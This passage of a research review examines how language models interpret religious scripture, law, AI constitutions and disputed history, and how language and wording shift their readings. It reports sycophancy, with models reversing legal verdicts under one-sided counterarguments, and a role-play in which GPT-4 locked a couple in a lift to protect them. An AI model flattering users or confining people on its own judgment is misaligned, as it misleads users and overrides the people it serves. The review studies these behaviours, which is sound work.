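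Atif and colleagues regard Gemini's caution as a strength. It prevented mistakes, but it also withheld a lot of useful information. Without the warning, 26% of Gemini's Arabic answers were fully correct and another 51% were partly correct. Abstaining is most valuable when a model declines only the questions it would get wrong, but Gemini seems to have declined almost every question. It answered only about five in that part of the test, too few to show how reliable it was when it did answer.

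Not knowing a ruling is also different from knowing that the schools disagree. If a user asks about the funeral prayer for an absent person without naming a school, the model would do better to report that two schools prescribe it and two do not. Answering "I don't know" would hide a disagreement the model could describe.

Few benchmarks reward such an answer, because it is hard to grade. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026) acknowledges that many Islamic questions have several valid answers across interpretive traditions, but limits its test to questions with a single answer grounded in a text. IslamicLegalBench, by Elmahjub and colleagues, covers seven schools of law. According to a summary in *JaleesBench* (2026), the best model was correct only 68% of the time and made things up in 21% of cases. These errors also limit how well a model could compare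 the schools, because it has to get the individual rulings right to describe a disagreement accurately.

### Disputed words in 1 Corinthians

The most direct test of how models read a biblical passage uses chapters 6 and 7 of Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, which discuss lawsuits, sex, marriage and slavery. The Greek is ambiguous in several places. In 7:21, for example, Paul tells slaves who could become free to "rather use" something, but does not name it. Some translators supply "freedom", so that Paul encourages them to become free, while others supply "slavery", so that he tells them to remain slaves.

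The preprint *THE FELLOWSHIP OF THY LLMs* (2026) compares how Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, Llama, DeepSeek and, as a control, an uncensored model answered identical prompts about the two chapters. By default, every platform resolved every ambiguous term in favour of the same interpretive tradition, without mentioning the ambiguity. After a challenge that the preprint calls "steelman prompting" (a steelman is the strongest version of a position one does not necessarily hold), every platform produced a different reading, which the preprint describes as more rigorous.

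This is close to a textbook case of ambiguity collapse. The models had enough information to construct another reading, but a user who did not know to challenge them would not have seen it.

But the study covers only one passage and six platforms, and the challenge may have invited agreement. If someone asks for the strongest alternative, a capable model will usually provide one, even if its first answer was better. The second answer may also be more rigorous just because the user asked for more careful work. To test this, a researcher could start with a model that gives the alternative reading and ask for the strongest case for the traditional one. If the second answer again seemed more rigorous, the challenge, rather than the reading, would probably explain the improvement.

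The preprint attributes the default reading to the models' sources. Of the commentaries the platforms recommended, 63% were by conservative evangelical scholars and none were by social-historical scholars, who interpret Paul's letters in light of conditions in places like Roman Corinth. The absence of one approach is striking, but the 63% is harder to judge without knowing what share of all commentaries on the letter conservative evangelicals wrote. The recommendations also don't show what shaped a model's reading, since a model could recommend these commentaries but have learned its interpretation from sermons or websites.

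An earlier experiment seemed to show the opposite leaning. In *Uncovering Theological and Ethical Biases in LLMs*, Elrod (2024) asked five models from 2023 to write five "missing" commandments and an extra chapter of the Book of Jonah. Elrod found a "progressive bias", with themes such as social justice and the environment. One of GPT-4 Turbo's commandments forbade people to exhaust the soil. But Elrod told the models to draw on their own moral principles and not to repeat any biblical commandment, which encouraged them to add modern concerns. The results are therefore mostly evidence of the models' opinions rather than of how they interpret scripture.

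Asking a model how it interprets the Bible is a poor substitute for these experiments. SharperIron's *Hermeneutic Priorities and Process in AI and LLMs* reports that when a theologian asked ChatGPT for its default method, it replied that it had no single "default hermeneutic" and could use whichever framework the user wanted. It may well be able to use many frameworks on request, but the study of 1 Corinthians suggests that it can still have a consistent default when nobody requests one.

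### Whose standard the grades reflect

Some benchmarks grade answers by a single tradition's standards, so a low score may mean that the model followed another tradition, tried to cover several, or made a mistake.

For its *AI Christian Benchmark*, The Gospel Coalition, a network of evangelical churches in the Reformed branch of Protestantism, put seven common questions to seven AI platforms, including "What is the gospel?" and "Did Jesus rise from the dead?" Seven scholars, mostly from evangelical colleges, churches and research institutes, graded the answers by hand. A score of 65 or more means an answer broadly reflects the Nicene Creed, a fourth-century statement of belief that Catholic, Orthodox and most Protestant churches accept. A score of 80 or more means it also reflects the Coalition's own founding documents and historic Protestant creeds.

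By this standard, a Catholic answer to "What is the gospel?" could be accurate and agree with the Nicene Creed but still score below 80, for example because it rejected the Protestant teaching that faith alone makes people right with God. Answers that described several religions' views also tended to score poorly. GPT-4o answered "Who is Jesus?" with separate Christian, Islamic, historical and other perspectives. The Gospel Coalition objected to this "all sides" approach because it made Christianity look like one option among many.

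DeepSeek R1 scored highest overall and Meta's Llama lowest. The Gospel Coalition concludes that the companies' alignment teams caused the differences, and cites the nearly identical opening sentences in many answers as evidence of human interference. Post-training probably contributes, but the evidence does not rule out other causes. The platforms differ in their training data, and Perplexity, which came second, searches the web. Training can also make an opening sentence so likely that a model repeats it, even if no one wrote it.

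The organisation notes that every platform can score 100 when prompted for an answer consistent with the Nicene Creed and a named tradition. The benchmark therefore measures which perspective the models adopt by default, and is a poor measure of how well they know Christian teaching. Several of the questions, such as "Did Jesus rise from the dead?", are also about what is true rather than what a text means, although an answer to that one could include a reading of the Gospels.

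The Gospel Coalition recommends that models answer questions about a religion with the consensus view of its followers and then offer other perspectives. This would work for beliefs that nearly all Christians share, but not for whether churches should baptise infants, on which Christians have no consensus.

In *IslamTrust*, Lahmar, Arafat and colleagues (2025) grade models by a standard of this kind, the ethical principles on which the Sunni schools agree. The best Arabic-focused model they tested matched these principles 66.5% of the time (71.4% in Arabic and 61.6% in English). Scores have since risen a lot, and five of the seven IslamTrust results in *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026) are above 94%. But because the test covers points of agreement, even a perfect score would not show how a model handles disputes between the Sunni schools. A model would also lose marks for giving the Shia answer where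 Shia teaching differs from the Sunni consensus.

Chao's benchmark also starts from a Protestant framework, but its criteria change with the question. An answer about Catholic teaching loses marks if it treats apostolic succession, the doctrine that bishops inherit their authority from Jesus's apostles, as a private opinion. Answers also lose marks for treating core beliefs, such as the Trinity, as optional. A historian who described the Trinity as one of several early Christian positions might therefore score badly, even though other historians would consider the answer fair.

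Chao also used the benchmark to test different instructions on 14 models across 120 scenarios, and found that asking a model to compare perspectives helped with disagreements between churches but could make answers worse on core doctrine or in urgent pastoral cases. For example, a person who asks whether the Bible requires them to stay with a spouse who makes them feel unsafe needs help with their safety before a survey of interpretations.

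### Advice about religion

Many people ask models what to do rather than what a text means, and two 2026 studies from a consortium of universities tested the advice models give. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) examined when models bring up religion. The researchers gave an answer full credit for mentioning any religion, religious leader or religious practice, including meditation.

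Models mentioned religion much less often than the surveyed Americans expected. For questions about grief and loss, people expected religion to come up 59% of the time, and models mentioned it 16% of the time, according to Axios. For personal ethics, the figures were 45% and 5%. But Wingate and colleagues had selected their 150 questions from a pool of 343 because those questions showed the largest gaps between people's expectations and models' answers, so the average gap across the whole pool would be smaller.

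Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, studied advice about conversion. A simulated user told each of 20 models that they had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another. The researchers used 14 religious and non-religious groups, which gave 182 possible conversions. GPT-5.4 then rated each answer from 1, strongly discouraging, to 7, strongly encouraging. For each group, the researchers calculated:

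Directional preference = average score for joining − average score for leaving

For example, if a model's answers averaged 5 for joining a religion and 3 for leaving it, the result would be +2. Across the models, Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism had the most positive results, and Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism had the most negative. Sunni and Shia Islam were both close to zero. But the models often disagreed. Some strongly favoured Buddhism and others disfavoured it, so its average was also near zero.

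Israelsen and colleagues do not call these differences bias. Religions vary in how much they demand of members and how open they are to converts, and a sensible adviser might take this into account. The differences are also poor evidence of how a model interprets scripture. Most English Bibles begin John's Gospel with "the Word was God", but the Jehovah's Witnesses' translation has "a god", which fits their belief that Jesus is not equal to God the Father. A model might discourage someone from joining the Witnesses and still explain their translation fairly, or encourage them to join without mentioning that the verse is disputed.

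## Constitutions, statutes and written rules

Lawyers, like religious scholars, belong to schools of interpretation with stated methods, so researchers can tell a model which school to follow and see whether its answer changes. But a court also has to decide the case before it, and its reading binds even people who disagree with it.

Originalists hold that a constitutional provision keeps the meaning it had when it became law. Most of them now take that to be the meaning the public would have understood at the time. Living constitutionalists hold that constitutional law should respond to changes in circumstances and values. Textualists apply a statute's words as an ordinary reader would have understood them when the legislature passed it. Purposivists choose the interpretation that best serves the legislature's aim in passing the statute.

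Law teachers often illustrate purposivism and textualism with the sign "no vehicles in the park". A purposivist would probably let an ambulance in, because the rule exists to keep visitors safe. Textualists would ask what an ordinary reader takes "vehicles" to mean, but they can disagree about the answer. Pruss and Allen (2025) note in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that one dictionary defines a vehicle as a means of carrying or transporting something. That definition covers a baby stroller, though few people would call a stroller a vehicle.

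### Two Supreme Court cases, four instructions

In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2025) tested how much the choice of school of interpretation matters. In 2024 they gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, and Claude 3 Opus the questions from two Supreme Court cases: whether states may ban elective abortions before a fetus is viable (*Dobbs*, 2022), and whether universities may consider race in admissions (*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, 2023). They told each model that it was a Supreme Court justice and asked it to write an opinion based on the law as of 1 June 2022, before either ruling.

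The two models gave the same answers as each other throughout:

| Instruction | Are all bans before viability unconstitutional? | Should the Court stop universities from considering race? |
|---|---|---|
| No method named | Yes | No |
| Liberal living constitutionalism | Yes | No |
| Originalism, short description | No | Yes |
| Originalism, long description | Yes | Yes |

When the prompt named no interpretive method, both models followed the precedents of the time, which protected abortion and allowed universities to consider race. The instruction to apply the law as of June 2022 may have encouraged this. But it did not determine the answers, because the originalist prompts contained the same instruction and the models still voted to abandon both precedents, as the Court did in the real cases.

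Under the long description of originalism, a text has a clear original meaning only if at least 75% of the public at the time would have recognised it. Otherwise, a judge may also consider precedent and moral reasoning. This description changed the abortion answer back. The admissions result is uncertain because the models overruled the precedent according to the article's table but kept it according to its discussion. On abortion alone, two descriptions of originalism led to opposite answers, so naming a school does not fully specify a reading.

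The models may also have relied more on originalism's reputation than on its method. According to Coan and Surden, most scholars agree that the Fourteenth Amendment, as the public originally understood it, allows affirmative action. But when given a brief instruction to be originalists, both models concluded that it was unconstitutional. Coan and Surden suggest that the models learned to associate originalism with political conservatism from their training data. If so, a user who asks for an originalist reading may get the conclusion that originalist judges usually reach, whether or not the historical evidence supports it.

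Coan and Surden then gave the models standard counterarguments, and both models reversed every answer. On abortion, for example, they pointed out that the Constitution does not mention it and that most states had banned it when the Fourteenth Amendment was adopted. They attribute the reversals to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. The prompts probably contributed, since the one on abortion presented only one side's arguments and told the model to "rewrite your decision". A better test would include some weak counterarguments, to see whether the models could tell them from strong ones.

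The researchers call this a simple illustration rather than a robust experiment, and both models are now out of date. Their more lasting point, which they call the "law of conservation of judgment", is that using a model does not remove the need for judgment. A judge who lets a model decide still has to choose which model to use, how to describe the method and which arguments to provide, and each choice can change the result.

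These choices are easy to miss when a question looks simple. Coan and Surden also asked the two models whether the governor of Colorado could stay in someone's house without permission under the Third Amendment, which restricts housing soldiers in private homes. The models reached opposite conclusions, partly because one applied the literal meaning of "soldier" and the other did not. Both answers were confident and coherent, so a user who asked only one model would have had no reason to suspect that the answer was disputed.

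### Precedent and newer models

A later study, *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), offers some evidence about current models, although it did not repeat this experiment. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 110 Supreme Court cases that each had one majority opinion and one dissent. The models received the facts and a yes/no legal question. With no further guidance, their answers matched the Court's ruling 91% of the time. Always giving the more common answer would have matched it 57% of the time.

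The researchers think the models mostly reproduced rulings from their training data, which seems likely because the cases were decided between 2005 and 2025. If so, the default answer is an unattributed report of what the majority held. It would also change when the Court changed its position, so a model trained after *Dobbs* would probably answer the abortion question differently from one trained before it.

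The researchers then asked the models to predict how a particular justice had answered, without naming the justice. They supplied a profile, based on the justice's earlier opinions, with scores on 14 questions of legal philosophy, such as whether judges should apply rules strictly or consider the consequences. Accuracy rose from 9% to 41% for justices who had dissented and fell from 91% to 83% for those in the majority.

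So a description of a judge's philosophy still changes newer models' answers, but often not enough to move them away from the Court's ruling. The profiles may also reveal a justice's politics, since one of the 14 questions is about conservative and liberal politics. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers removed that question, but the other scores may still partly reflect a justice's politics.

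Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, report a result that is harder to explain by memory, because they altered the case. They gave GPT-4o an appeal based on the trial of a Yugoslav general convicted of aiding war crimes. The dispute was whether "aiding and abetting" requires support specifically directed at the crimes. Half the runs included a precedent that established this requirement, and the other half included one that rejected it. The researchers also varied whether the defendant seemed remorseful or contemptuous of the court.

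When the precedent supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in 49 of 50 runs. It did so significantly less often when the precedent went against the conviction, and the defendant's attitude made no significant difference. In an earlier experiment with the same materials, 31 US federal judges had favoured the sympathetic defendant and given the precedent little weight. Law students had behaved more like GPT-4o.

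A formalist, who thinks judges should stick to legal rules, might therefore consider GPT-4o the better judge. But the precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so a judge who thought it wrong could reasonably decline to follow it. The experiment also covers only one dispute, and GPT-4o worked from its own summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment because the originals were too long.

### What "landscaping" means

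Judges themselves have begun to consult chatbots. The best-known US example is the Eleventh Circuit's *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024). James Snell, an Alabama landscaper, was sued over an in-ground trampoline he had installed. His insurance covered claims arising from "landscaping", but the insurer refused to defend him. Kevin Newsom, one of the three appeal judges, asked ChatGPT and another chatbot what "landscaping" ordinarily means and whether it includes installing an in-ground trampoline.

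The chatbots suggested that it does, but the insurer won, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2024). The court could decide the case without accepting or rejecting their definition of "landscaping", because Snell had stated in his insurance application that he did not install playground equipment, and under Alabama law the application was part of the policy. In a separate opinion, Newsom proposed chatbots as "one implement among several in the textualist toolkit".

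Newsom argued that models learn from a huge range of everyday writing, account for context and are easy for anyone to use. He also thought they were probably harder to manipulate than dictionaries, where a judge can pick a convenient definition. Later in 2024 he consulted chatbots again, in a case about whether a robber who threatens someone with a gun has "physically restrained" them.

Newsom's proposal resembles "generative interpretation", a method that the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had put forward for contracts. Posner and Saran describe two of Arbel and Hoffman's examples, one of which is a royalty agreement that mentions a music publisher's "other affiliates". Several models interpreted the phrase to include affiliates that the publisher acquired later, whereas New York's highest court had limited it to those that existed when the parties signed.

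The other example is an insurance policy that mentions a "flood". Arbel and Hoffman used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent how words are used, to measure how close other terms are to "flood". "Heavy rainfall" was closer than "burst pipe". A measurement like this could indicate how ambiguous a term is, which a single answer from a chatbot does not. But words can be close because they often appear together, so closeness does not establish that the policy covers one event and excludes the other.

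Critics question both how well models interpret legal texts and whether they should be used for it at all. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* that judges should not ask a chatbot for a word's ordinary meaning, because a slight and perhaps unintended change in the wording of the question can reverse the answer. They would let judges use a chatbot to look for overlooked arguments. The judge can then assess each argument on its merits, so the reliability of the chatbot's own verdict matters less.

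Pruss and Allen think the project would fail even if models perfectly predicted what ordinary people think. They argue that deciding what a law requires involves value judgments, and that predicting public opinion doesn't give a model the democratic authority to make them. They cite a 2022 ruling in which a Florida judge struck down the federal mask mandate for public transport. The judge found that "sanitation" can mean either cleaning something or keeping it clean, and chose the first meaning partly because it is more common. But how common a meaning is across all writing is weak evidence of what the word means in a public health statute. A model that defaults to a word's most common meaning would make the same mistake.

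### Nine versions of one question

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested whether models give stable answers about ordinary meaning and whether those answers match what people think. They used 138 invented insurance disputes based on real policies. In one, a minor accident damages the GPS in a man's car, and the question is whether a GPS counts as a car "accessory". An earlier study had put the same disputes to 1,338 native English speakers in the US and collected about 30 answers per dispute.

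The researchers asked 15 models about each dispute in nine ways. In some versions, they asked whether the policy covered the person, ending the question with "yes or no" or "no or yes". In others, they asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the person was covered, or not covered, and in two they offered options A and B. The facts and the policy stayed the same, so a consistent model would reach the same verdict all nine times.

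That happened in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. With Llama 3.3 70B, changing "do you agree that John is covered?" to "do you agree that John is not covered?" changed the share of verdicts favouring coverage by 46 percentage points. A lawyer could therefore try different wordings until the model gave the desired answer.

Requiring nine identical verdicts is strict, though. One version asked whether the model disagreed that the person was not covered, which is confusing for people too. The table therefore counts the disputes in which a model gave the same verdict for at least seven of the nine versions. It also shows how well each model's answers matched human opinion with the version that worked best for that model.

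| Model | Same verdict in at least 7 of 9 versions | Best match with people (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125 of 138 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 7B | 98 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 0.52 |
| Ministral 8B | 49 | 0.27 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 30 | 0.18 |

The researchers compared the percentage of people who thought the policy covered the loss with the difference between the probabilities that the model assigned to "covered" and "not covered". R² is the share of the variation in that percentage that the model's answers can account for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

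GPT-4 was much more consistent than the headline result suggests. Gemma 7B was fairly consistent, but its answers had almost no relation to what people think. *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (Kieffaber, 2026) argues that textualists must accept a hypothetical AI judge if it is more predictable than human judges, because predictability is the only value that guides textualism. Textualists who care about ordinary meaning could use these results to reply that a predictable judge can still get that meaning wrong.

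GPT-4's answers predicted the majority view in 83% of the disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The researchers used people's survey answers to set the cut-off between the two verdicts, so a judge without a survey would probably do worse. In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub cracks and leaks paint, and the policy covers water damage from an "internal source". GPT-4 gave a probability close to 100% that the policy covered the damage, but only 17% of people thought it did.

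Purushothama and colleagues discuss a study by Eric Martínez in which GPT-4 matched the majority of laypeople on 78% of the terms tested, all from real US cases. Courts do not always agree with the public either, and Martínez concluded that models can track the popular view at least as reliably as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives no dependable sign of when it is wrong.

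Most of the 15 models were small or had little training beyond predicting text. The researchers chose them to test Newsom's argument that training on huge amounts of ordinary writing teaches a model ordinary meaning. The results count against that argument, but they are weaker evidence about current models. In a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to changes in the question but still did not match human judgments well. So consistency may be improving faster than agreement with ordinary readers.

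### Whether models read rules broadly or narrowly

AI companies also write rules that their own models have to interpret. In Anthropic's method, constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises answers according to a list of written principles, and developers then train a model on the results. If the model interprets a principle in an unexpected way, its interpretation becomes part of the training.

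*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation in which GPT-4 played a robot lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or, through inaction, allow them to come to harm. When told of a deadly virus outside, GPT-4 locked a couple in the lift to protect them. A narrower interpretation of "harm", or a broader one that included being locked up, could have led it to let them out.

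To measure such tendencies, the researchers adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. Each model did this three times, once told to interpret the rule narrowly, once told to interpret it broadly, and once given no instructions about interpretation. The researchers kept only the cases where the narrow and broad readings gave opposite verdicts, then checked which one matched the verdict given without instructions.

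One rule is that a reply must not be "harmful or offensive to any non-western cultural tradition". If a reply criticises the historical practice of foot-binding in China, a model might judge that it complies under a narrow interpretation, because it does not insult Chinese culture, but breaks the rule under a broad one, because some people could take offence. If the same model judges without instructions that the reply complies, its default in this case is narrow. Each match with the broad interpretation scores +1 and each match with the narrow one scores −1, so a model that matched the broad interpretation in 70 of 100 such cases would average +0.4.

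This is one of the few experiments that measure a default reading directly. It compares each model's default answers with those it gives when instructed how to read the rule, so the researchers did not have to decide which interpretation was correct. All five models favoured broad interpretations on average, but this varied by rule. Most favoured narrow interpretations of the rule about non-Western traditions and of one about avoiding toxicity and racism. Broad interpretations dominated for rules about minimising existential risks to humanity and about supporting "life, liberty, and personal security".

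A tendency to answer "complies" could also explain this pattern. The two rules that the models tended to read narrowly mainly forbid things, and a prohibition is easier to comply with when read narrowly. The two they tended to read broadly require something positive, which is easier to satisfy when read broadly. For example, helpful advice about a bicycle repair supports personal security only in a broad sense. Comparing the results for all the prohibitions with those for all the positive duties would help show whether the models prefer a particular way of interpreting rules or just tend to answer "complies".

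The legal labels are also approximate. He and colleagues compare the narrow instruction to textualism and the broad one to purposivism, but a purposivist who lets an ambulance into the park reads "no vehicles" more narrowly than its words suggest. The results therefore don't show that models are purposivists by default.

### How much the models disagree

He and colleagues also measured how often the five models disagreed with one another when they had no instructions about interpretation. They used Shannon entropy:

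D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of the panel that gives verdict y. If three models say that a reply complies with a rule and two say that it does not, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4:

D = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4) ≈ 0.442 + 0.529 ≈ 0.97 bits

A four-to-one split gives 0.72 bits, and a unanimous panel gives 0. With two possible verdicts, this measure equals the normalised entropy that Brown and colleagues calculated for human annotators.

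For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. This happened in more than 85% of conversations for two rules, one about equality and fair treatment and the other about desiring only humanity's benefit. With five models, even a little individual variation can produce high rates of dissent. If each model independently departed from the usual verdict 15% of the time, at least one would do so in about 56% of conversations (1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.56).

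### Noise to remove or disagreement to show

He et al. mostly treat disagreement as a problem to reduce. They first told all five models to use the same interpretive strategy, taken from a set of 12 based on legal methods. For the five rules with the most disagreement, entropy was highest or nearly highest when the models were given no strategy. Many of the strategies reduced disagreement on some rules, but only a few did so on the rule about humanity's benefit.

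They also had a model rewrite five rules to make them less ambiguous. To measure the effect, they had a single model judge each version using all 12 strategies. The table shows the average entropy for three of the rules.

| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
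| Respect everyone's privacy, independence and property | Do not infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |

Most of the seven people who checked the rewritten rules saw no substantial change in meaning. But the first two changes turn a positive duty into a prohibition. A pasta recipe obviously doesn't promote torture, but people could disagree about whether it discourages torture. Much of the agreement about what complies may therefore come from making the rule less demanding, which is a decision about what the rule should require as well as a clarification.

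The researchers acknowledge that vague wording can help lawmakers compromise and leave room for unforeseen circumstances. They argue that legal systems control the freedom this gives judges through appeals, precedents and published reasons, and that AI training has no equivalent. Without such controls, the meaning of a vague rule may depend on whatever interpretation the model applying it happens to use.

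Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry more about losing legitimate meanings. In their view, a rule that all models interpret in the same way could be a case of ambiguity collapse, because nobody has debated the interpretation the models settled on. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes holding that debate by having the public help write an AI constitution and revise it over time. It borrows the idea from living constitutionalism, but people would change the text itself rather than reinterpret an old one.

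Both sides are right about different kinds of disagreement. If a model changes its verdict because the question ends in "no or yes", the change reflects no view of the text, and removing it loses nothing. If two models consistently give different verdicts because one counts emotional harm and the other doesn't, their disagreement reflects a real choice about what the rule means. Entropy is the same in both cases if the panel splits three to two. Putting several equivalent versions of the question to each model would help distinguish them, because a verdict based on a stable interpretation would stay the same across versions.

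How much disagreement to keep also depends on the task. Someone whose post is removed by a moderation system can reasonably expect the same verdict as anyone else who wrote the same thing, while someone who asks what a constitutional provision means needs to know if judges are divided over it. Models can partly indicate such disagreement when the format allows it. Zheng and colleagues let models answer "Unknown/Hard to Say" when classifying the philosophy behind an opinion, and every model chose that answer more often when the three legally trained annotators disagreed. When Coan and Surden asked for various perspectives on the governor and the Third Amendment, ChatGPT gave textualist and originalist readings along with others based on privacy, federalism and the structure of the Constitution.

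## How readings of history and culture change with language, wording and asker

The language of a request, its loaded words and what users reveal about themselves could each push a model towards one side of a dispute. If they do, the model has several default readings of a text, and two people who ask about the same passage may get different readings without knowing it. Changing "yes or no" to "no or yes" in a question can also alter a model's verdict on an insurance policy, but there is no reason to expect that change to favour a particular school of thought or country.

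Researchers have tested how language, wording and asker affect models' answers, but mostly with questions about history or requests for opinions. They have rarely given models a text to interpret.

### Who invented the radio?

Russians often credit Alexander Popov with inventing the radio, and Italians credit Guglielmo Marconi. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, in 12 languages, about 21 disputes over inventions and discoveries, and collected about 76,000 answers. Some prompts took the form "Who invented X?" and others named two candidates. The table shows how often the answers mentioned six of the claimants.

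| Claimant | Associated language | Mentioned in that language | Mentioned in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popov (radio) | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Santos-Dumont (aeroplane) | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Meucci (telephone) | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| Wright brothers (aeroplane) | English | 99% | 98% |
| Newton (calculus) | English | 100% | 100% |

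Across all claimants, asking in the language associated with a claimant raised the odds of a mention by 80%. Someone mentioned in half of the answers in other languages would be mentioned in about 64% of the answers in their associated language. Famous English-speaking claimants gained almost nothing because the models nearly always mentioned them anyway.

Only 4.6% of the models' answers presented one inventor as settled fact when credit was disputed. The figure was 23.6% for insulin, where the Canadian Frederick Banting is much better known than his Romanian rival, Nicolae Paulescu. Answers gave a single name 3.1% of the time when the question named two candidates and 11.2% of the time when it was open.

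Guey and colleagues counted who appeared in an answer, so an answer that mentions Popov only to reject his claim counts the same as one that credits him. The study therefore shows that language changes which positions a user hears about, but it does not show that models take Russia's side in Russian. The models nearly always replied in the language of the question, so the effect could come from either the question's language or the answer's. Asking in Russian for an answer in English would help separate the two.

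### National history and disputed territory

Hungary and Romania have long disputed the history of Transylvania, which became part of Romania after the First World War. In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025) asked 13 models whether 14 statements about Romania's past were accurate. They asked in Romanian, Hungarian, English and Russian, and required a yes or no answer.

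In all four languages, the models almost always agreed that Ion Antonescu's wartime regime was responsible for crimes committed during the Holocaust in Romania. They agreed much less about whether Transylvania had a Romanian majority in 1918. On that statement, the Hungarian answers scored only 0.38 for agreement with the overall consensus, where 1 is complete agreement.

That result fits the national dispute, but the study's lowest score fits one less neatly. Russian answers scored 0.15 on whether the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu's early contributions to public welfare were "irrefutable". A slightly stronger or weaker translation of that word could change a yes to a no. Even within one language, when the researchers repeated a question four times, the models gave the same answer every time in only 75% to 81% of cases, so some of the differences between languages may be chance.

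*This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) provides 726 multiple-choice questions about 251 disputed territories, in English and the claimants' languages. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) includes a case study of the Spratly Islands, which six countries dispute. GPT-4o assigned the islands to China when asked in Chinese, and to Vietnam when asked in Vietnamese or English. But it also chose Vietnam when asked in Malay and Tagalog, although Malaysia and the Philippines have claims of their own.

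The Chinese answers changed to Vietnam when the researchers supplied English documents, even though most of the retrieved documents were neutral. When a chatbot searches the web, the language of its sources may therefore matter as well as the language of the question.

### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

The largest language experiment concerns opinions about the war in Ukraine. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with ten pairs of statements. One pair blamed the war on NATO's expansion or on Russia's expansionist foreign policy. The score for each language was:

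Balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements

A model's balance is its average score for the pro-Russian statements minus its average for the pro-Ukrainian ones, so averages of 20 and 75 give a balance of −55. The pooled balance was negative in all 112 languages, favouring the pro-Ukrainian statements. It was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian and −42.7 in Mandarin. Across 35 countries, the balance in the national languages correlated at 0.57 with the share of people who viewed Russia favourably.

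The weakest support for Ukraine, −27.3, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Chupilkin points out that the country has military ties with Russia, but poor comprehension of Sango could produce the same result. It may lead a model to give every statement a middling score, which moves the balance towards zero. This is much less plausible for Russian and Mandarin, which have plenty of training text.

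In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 political issues, seven of which were disputes between countries with different languages. Seven of the models also answered translated questions. On those seven disputes, the models' positions reversed completely between the two languages in 36.7% of cases, presumably 18 of the 49 combinations of model and issue. GPT-4o mini, for example, supported Greece's claim to the Aegean islands in Greek and Türkiye's in Turkish. The researchers conclude that models tend to support the side whose language the prompt uses.

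The tendency is real in some disputes, but most positions did not reverse, and some reversals may have been unrelated to language. On Kashmir, eight of the nine models gave conflicting answers even to English paraphrases of one question. Translation errors may also have caused some reversals. The printed Russian prompt about Ukraine asks which side "acted" in the conflict, while the English prompt asks which side was justified.

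That mistake apparently did no harm, because none of the seven models changed sides on the war. This agrees with Chupilkin's results. A change of language may only weaken a model's support for a side it strongly favours, but it could reverse the model's answer when it has little preference, as perhaps with the Aegean islands.

### Why language might matter

Texts in different languages often give different accounts of the same events. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) compared articles on three contentious events in Romanian history in five languages and found that their narratives differed. The Russian account of the Soviet occupation of Bessarabia in 1940 also changed significantly in 2024. A model trained on these articles could learn a different history in each language.

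Guey and colleagues tested a simple version of this explanation by adjusting for the length of each claimant's Wikipedia article in the language of the question. The effect of language barely changed. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because an article's length does not show whom it credits and Wikipedia is a small part of what models learn from.

Alali and colleagues also attribute the effect to pre-training. By contrast, Stuart Bladon and Brinnae Bent, in a 2026 paper, trace much of models' geopolitical bias to post-training and say the language of the prompt amplifies it. Retraining a model with altered text in just one language would help settle the question.

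### Loaded words and built-in assumptions

People on opposite sides of an issue often use different words for the same thing. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' political positions follow those words, a tendency they call ideological mimicry. They asked seven open-weight and three closed models questions on ten topics, with versions of the questions written for the US, the UK and Australia.

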